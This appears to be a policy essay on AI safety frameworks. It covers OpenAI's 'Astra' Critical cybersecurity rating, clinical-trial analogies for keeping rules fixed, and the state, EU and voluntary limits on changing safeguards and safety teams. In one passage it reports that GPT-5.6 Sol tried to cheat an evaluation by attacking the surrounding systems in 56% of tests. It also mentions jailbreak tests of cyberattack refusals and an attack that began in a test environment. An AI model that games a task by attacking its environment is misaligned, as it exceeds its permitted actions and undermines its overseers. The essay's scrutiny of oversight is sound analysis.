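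During these four weeks, OpenAI tightened some of its working rules, loosened none, and left its framework unchanged. The changes affected the outcome, because the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The designation used wording that OpenAI had published in April 2025, more than sixteen months earlier, when nobody could have known how Astra would score, so outsiders can take the rating at face value. They would have learned much less if OpenAI had published a new definition of Critical on 18 August and then judged Astra against it.

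The release decision is harder to assess. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework had no Critical standard for judging them. OpenAI did not amend the framework, but the effect on outsiders was similar to that of a late amendment.

### One framework for many models

Developers need to be able to revise a framework because it has to outlast any one model. But the argument for fixed rules requires only that each model stay under the version it started with, so the company could still write a new version for the next model.

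Some clinical trials already work this way. The RECOVERY trial, which began in Britain in March 2020, tested many treatments for Covid-19 in hospital patients under one protocol. The researchers repeatedly amended the protocol to add and drop treatments. They kept judging treatments mainly by how many patients died within 28 days, so adding a drug did not change the test for drugs already in the trial.

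An AI developer would sometimes have to apply two versions of the rules at once, the old one to a model it had nearly finished testing and the new one to a model it had just started testing. This would be inconvenient, but the developer could name the version that applied in each system card.

Defining a single model is harder. Companies update their models often, and a rule that fixed the framework version for every model called "Astra" could keep them all under the same version for years. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or when a change in how customers can use a model makes existing reports outdated. A workable rule could apply the framework version in force on the day each new assessment began.

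### Dangers nobody foresaw

AI developers understand the risks of their models less well than drug companies understand those of most drugs, so any rule they write in advance will miss something. In 2025, ailabwatch said the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded "extremely high", but a model reached it within seventeen months.

Clinical trials can also produce unexpected results. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, to people who had survived heart attacks. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives, and few people expected the drugs to increase deaths. But 56 of the 730 patients on either drug died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebos. In April 1989, on the advice of the monitoring committee, the researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide but continued testing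 a third drug.

The committee could stop the trial without redefining success, because a trial's rules allow it to be stopped for an unexpected harm. A fixed framework could allow the same. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models a very difficult task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI added this test late and with a particular danger in mind, but it gave Astra another way to fail without removing any existing ones.

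Ignorance is a weaker reason for relaxing a rule. In late November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, these limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The rules for each model could still stay fixed, as long as developers moved a limit before testing the model that needed the higher one. If confidence grows only while a finished model awaits release, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer is more confident or just impatient.

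### When the rule is wrong

Keeping the rules fixed while a decision is pending is hardest to defend when a rule wrongly blocks a safe model. If a rule wrongly lets a dangerous model through, the company can be stricter than the rule requires without changing it.

ExploitBench shows how a rule could go wrong in this way. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws in the benchmark during training, in which case a perfect score could partly reflect memory. If the framework had stated that any score above 90% meant Critical, following it to the letter would have required OpenAI to impose its strictest safeguards because of that score, even if Astra had done poorly on everything else.

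Researchers who find such a problem can change the methods or outcomes after the trial has begun, but under CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, they should disclose important changes and give their reasons. Good reports include the planned analysis and label any analysis added later as unplanned. OpenAI did much the same with ExploitBench. It published the perfect score and explained its doubts about it, then built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

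A company that thinks a threshold is bad can override it instead of amending it. OpenAI's leadership already has the power to accept a model's remaining risks, so it could leave the written rule in place, record that the model had failed, and publish its reasons for going ahead. Anyone could then see the size of the exception, whereas amending the rule would let the model pass with no exception on record.

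The rule would mean little if overrides became routine. But outsiders could count the overrides, whereas they can't count how often a company quietly rewrites the threshold instead.

### Stricter and looser changes

Barring all rule changes while a decision is pending would be a mistake, since it would have prevented OpenAI from tightening its security on 7 August. AI developers could instead apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to the next model. The FDA accepts a similar asymmetry in clinical trials, where stopping for harm usually requires less proof than stopping for benefit.

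When a revision tightens some clauses and loosens others, the simplest answer is to apply the stricter version of each clause to any model already in testing. For o3, OpenAI would have published a persuasion rating, as the beta version of its Preparedness Framework required, and measured help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, as version 2 required. That would have added some work, but the two requirements do not conflict. If the stricter clauses did conflict, the company would need to keep all the old clauses.

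Stricter rules also have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, including for people doing legitimate defensive security work. Every week of delay left those defenders with a weaker tool. A committee that stops the trial of a good drug because of a chance run of side effects also does harm, and usually nobody discovers the mistake.

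The argument for treating late loosening differently from late tightening is that a company can usually correct an excess of caution later. Ailabwatch argued that misuse is also fairly easy to correct if customers can reach a model only through the company's own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company could withdraw the model. This is a fair point about ordinary misuse, and it weakens the objection to late loosening. It does not apply to a model whose weights have been stolen, or to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment rather than with a customer.

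### What a fixed version would have required for Astra

A workable rule would have four parts:

- The company records which version is in force when it first tests a model under the framework.
- A later loosening applies only to models whose testing begins after the company publishes it, while a tightening applies at once.
- If the framework leaves a standard undefined, the company publishes one before it tests the model's safeguards.
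- If the company overrides the framework, it says so when it announces its decision.

Version 2 had been in force since April 2025, so the exact date when OpenAI first tested Astra does not matter. Much of what the company did already complied with version 2.

| Requirement in version 2 | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| Judge the model against the published Critical threshold | Applied both routes to Critical as written in 2025 |
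| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of its new controls and let other work on Astra continue |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added stricter isolation, network controls and monitoring |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged that they were sufficient, without publishing a pass mark |
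| Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards | Did not mention the group when announcing the designation |

The second row is the most difficult. If the controls that OpenAI introduced in August amounted to a Critical standard, the company could continue any work that met them. If they did not, it should have stopped all development of Astra once the model reached Critical. OpenAI never described the controls as a Critical standard. On 7 August, it had decided only that Astra might be Critical. In its separate framework for legal compliance, OpenAI wrote that it had previously treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August, more than three weeks before the formal designation.

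The third part of the rule would have changed the most. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other safeguards would have had to stop the remaining 8.5%. Without a pass mark, an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was better than OpenAI required, just enough, or less than it had hoped for. Under a fixed-version rule, the company would have had to publish the required figure for each layer of protection, or for all of them together, before running the tests.

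Doing this in August might have delayed the release by some weeks. OpenAI could have avoided the delay by writing the standard earlier, as it had expected to do. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, almost six months before it found that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic's original promise, to define each level before training a model at the level below, would have required OpenAI to write the standard in time. In Astra's case, then, the argument for keeping rules fixed counts against OpenAI for revising its framework too late, because it should have finished the revision it needed before the tests began.

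A duty to explain changes afterwards would have been a weak substitute. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework gives the company up to 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons. If the same rule had covered the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had loosened it on 18 August, the company could have waited until 17 September to publish its reasons, two weeks after the rollout began.

Keeping the text fixed would not have prevented disputes about its meaning. In February, Nolan reported safety experts' claim that OpenAI had failed to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex the protections against misalignment that version 2 requires for a model rated High in cybersecurity. The company replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of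 the risk, but not in the adjacent list of required safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, though not the natural one. A rule about which version applies would not have prevented that reading, because OpenAI had not changed the text. Outsiders could at least argue about it using the same text as the company.

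## What limits a company's freedom to make these changes

California requires large AI developers to publish and explain material changes to their safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose the same duty. None of the three laws lets the state refuse a change or stops a company from closing a safety team. The European Union's code of practice covers in more detail who is responsible for safety inside a company, and OpenAI has accepted some limits on changes to its board's safety committee.

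### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Under AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and "internal governance practices". The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a company could lawfully choose a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

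Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Deleting a threshold would surely count. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude more insiders from its security standard, which it logged as a minor revision, would have been harder to classify. The duty applies whether a change tightens or loosens the framework, and no official has to decide whether the justification is adequate.

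SB 53's duty to comply is stronger. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But if a model fails a threshold, the company can avoid the penalty by loosening the threshold before it releases the model. Outsiders would be better off if the company openly overrode the threshold, because the failure would stay on record. Unless the framework allows overrides, though, SB 53 gives the company a reason to amend the threshold instead.

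It is unclear which of OpenAI's frameworks SB 53 makes binding. Not For Private Gain argues that the law's penalties apply to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for legal compliance, and that this framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework omits the duty to halt development at the Critical level, for example, and largely covers models that OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally. If the group is right, OpenAI could loosen a threshold in the Preparedness Framework and SB 53 would not require it to explain the change.

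The law's definition of a framework supports a counterargument. It covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit. Critics relied on the Preparedness Framework when they said that OpenAI broke California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but the newer document did not exist yet. California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53, so no court has had to choose between the two documents.

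An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats the 30-day duty almost word for word. It requires slightly more in the framework itself, since a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

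New York's more important addition is a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services. The department has broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use these powers to define "material modification". The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

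Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, imposes the same duty to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the law's size test, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires such an audit, and that Illinois has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

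Of all the provisions in these state laws, the audit comes closest to protecting a safety body. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for applying the framework. If a company closed its assessment team and gave no senior employee the job, an auditor should notice. An auditor might also find that the person in charge has no budget or cannot delay a launch.

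This protects a responsibility rather than a team, which seems right, since a company may have good reasons to reorganise. But an auditor who visits once a year may arrive eleven months after a team closes, when most of its staff have gone. The company can redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, members of the public cannot sue in Illinois or New York if they think the company has broken the law.

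### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

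Under that chapter, a company that updates its framework must record how and why it did so in a changelog, with a version number and a date. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update, much sooner than the American states require. The company needs to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

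The chapter also requires a company's framework to explain how it divides responsibility for risk among its board, its executives, the teams that do the work and those who check it. The company must give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. It must reassess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened the framework or its own compliance. Losing most of its testers could be such a reason. The code does not require a company to keep any particular team, but one that closed a team might have to show that it still had the people to do the work.

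The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. By December the office had held these powers for four months, which is little time for a case to end in a fine.

### OpenAI's undertakings about its safety committee

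OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and in return it made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee. Neither OpenAI nor the California Attorney General can end their signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) without the other's consent. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

The agreement requires the committee to remain a committee of the nonprofit and bars its chair from sitting on the company's board. It also protects the committee's power to halt a release even if the model has passed "the applicable risk thresholds". So if OpenAI's managers loosened a threshold to let a model through, the committee could still stop the release without showing that any rule had been broken.

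OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't say how far in advance, so notice could arrive the day before the change. For other events, such as a change in who controls the company, the agreement requires at least 21 days' notice and lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan. The clause on the committee gives the attorney general no power to veto a change, though he could argue in court that the change broke another part of the agreement.

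The committee's power over the company comes from a contract between the company and the nonprofit, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send California the contract and any material amendments, but it has not published them. Not For Private Gain points out that the public therefore does not know which decisions count as relating to safety and security. If the contract defines these narrowly, the committee could have little to approve.

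Delaware's terms are similar. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must also give that state advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That might include replacing most of the committee's members, which California's clause on authority would not clearly cover. Neither state requires reasons for removing a member. The membership rules mainly protect the position of chair. Zico Kolter had to hold it when the restructuring took effect, but OpenAI did not promise to keep him.

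One of the undertakings has probably influenced who oversees OpenAI. It gave the company a year to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to have met Delaware's version of the requirement, about a month before the deadline. California's version refers to a "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already on the board in 2025. OpenAI may have wanted to appoint Christiano anyway, but the deadline gave it a reason to do so promptly.

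The agreements do not mention the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group or the procedure for amending the framework. OpenAI could disband both bodies and rewrite the procedure without notifying either state, unless the changes also affected the committee's powers or the company's governance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promised to monitor its models, "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. It also promised to designate an independent board committee to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company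 fixed any problems they found.

On paper, the accord covers the safety bodies themselves better than the state laws do. A signatory would break its promise if it disbanded its board committee or closed its internal team without replacing it. The promise about auditors is looser. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document does not name a common auditor or a single way of testing.

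Nobody can enforce the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". A company that advertised a safety committee it had already closed might break general consumer law, but any penalty would be for the false advertising rather than the closure. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

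### If a developer closes a team and then loosens a threshold

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a developer closes its assessment team and moves the twelve members to product groups. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that helps novices make a known biological weapon. On 8 March the company changes the framework so that the safeguards apply only if a model also helps experts devise new weapons. The company is large enough to be covered by all three state laws, and it has signed the EU code and the White House accord.

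| Instrument | Team closed on 1 March | Threshold loosened on 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, unless the framework gives the team a task | Publish the new text and a justification by 7 April |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, but the next audit should examine who is now in charge | The same |
| EU code of practice | Correct the framework if its account of who is responsible is out of date; keep enough people on the work | Record the reasons and give the AI Office the new text by 15 March |
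| Undertakings, if the developer is OpenAI | Probably nothing | Nothing, but the safety committee can still halt a release |
| White House accord | Keep some internal team that checks the controls | Nothing specific |

No instrument in the table requires a company to get approval for either step, and none links the two. A regulator might still worry more about a looser threshold if the company had just disbanded the team that tested against it.

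The legal effect of the first step depends heavily on the framework's wording. If the framework reads "the Assessment Team will test every model before release", the company will break it, and therefore SB 53, if it releases a model the team has not tested without first amending the framework. The company could remove the team's name on 8 March along with the old threshold, but would then have to justify both changes. If the framework reads only "we will test every model", closing the team has no effect under SB 53. The law thus gives companies a reason to leave safety bodies out of their frameworks, or to describe them as vaguely as OpenAI did in 2025.

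Suppose the company then releases a model on 20 March that helps novices but not experts. The model would have needed the extra safeguards under the old threshold but does not under the new one. The company must publish a transparency report by the day of release, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. A careful reader might notice that the threshold had changed. But the company can wait another 18 days, while customers are using the model, before publishing the new framework and its reasons. The AI Office would have known about the change by 15 March at the latest, and could ask the company to restrict the model in Europe.

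### How outsiders would find out

Volunteers and campaign groups have spotted many of the changes to published frameworks. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker follows changes to AI companies' policies, and METR keeps a list of published frameworks. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website some commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic had not announced the deletion. After press reports, it said it still stood by the commitments.

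A tracker would detect the loosened threshold in the example as soon as the company published it, but it would miss the team's closure, because a company can close a team without changing any website. People learned of OpenAI's closures from journalists and departing staff, and employees are still the most likely source of information about the next closure.

SB 53 protects those employees if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed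 to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Closing a team could weaken this protection, because it depends on the employee's job. One of the twelve testers, now working on a product, may no longer count as responsible for assessing risk. California's general whistleblower law would still cover her if she reported a breach of SB 53. But closing the team may not breach anything, and her claim would be weaker if she reported only that the closure was dangerous.

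New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes those in Illinois's law as stronger than California's, but the main features it lists, an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, are also in California's SB 53.

OpenAI's embedded assessors, who come from four outside organisations, could in principle notice things that a tracker cannot detect. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that many safety researchers thought the programme announced in November fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none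 could read the company's internal Slack messages.

According to Apollo Research, one of the four, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can speak with Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a reorganisation therefore could not raise it with Apollo in confidence unless already on that list. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to outside assessors.

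OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

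Both sides may be right, because access to models and access to people are useful for different things. An assessor with the model can check whether a safeguard works, but needs to talk to staff or read their messages to learn that the people who maintained it have just moved to other teams. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, but OpenAI has assigned them specific safety questions, and the survival of its safety bodies does not appear to be one of them.

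### Why a trial sponsor is more cautious

A drug company also faces few legal limits on changing a trial, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA accepts the evidence. The FDA can refuse approval because of a suspicious change, even if nobody proves that the company cheated.

An AI developer can sell its model on the day it declares the assessment complete. If a state objects, the burden is on its attorney general to go to court and show that the company broke a duty. Loosening a threshold doesn't break a duty if the company publishes its reasons in time.

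The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, and an order to withdraw a model could cost it more. Of all these limits, the EU's powers come closest to what a drug sponsor faces, though the AI Office could normally use them only after a model was already in use.

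Customers could apply some of the same pressure. A hospital or government department could refuse to buy a model if its developer had loosened the relevant threshold shortly before release, without having to prove bad faith. But it would need to know about the change when it signed the contract, and under the state laws it might have to wait 30 days for the new text and up to a year for an Illinois auditor's report on who had applied it.
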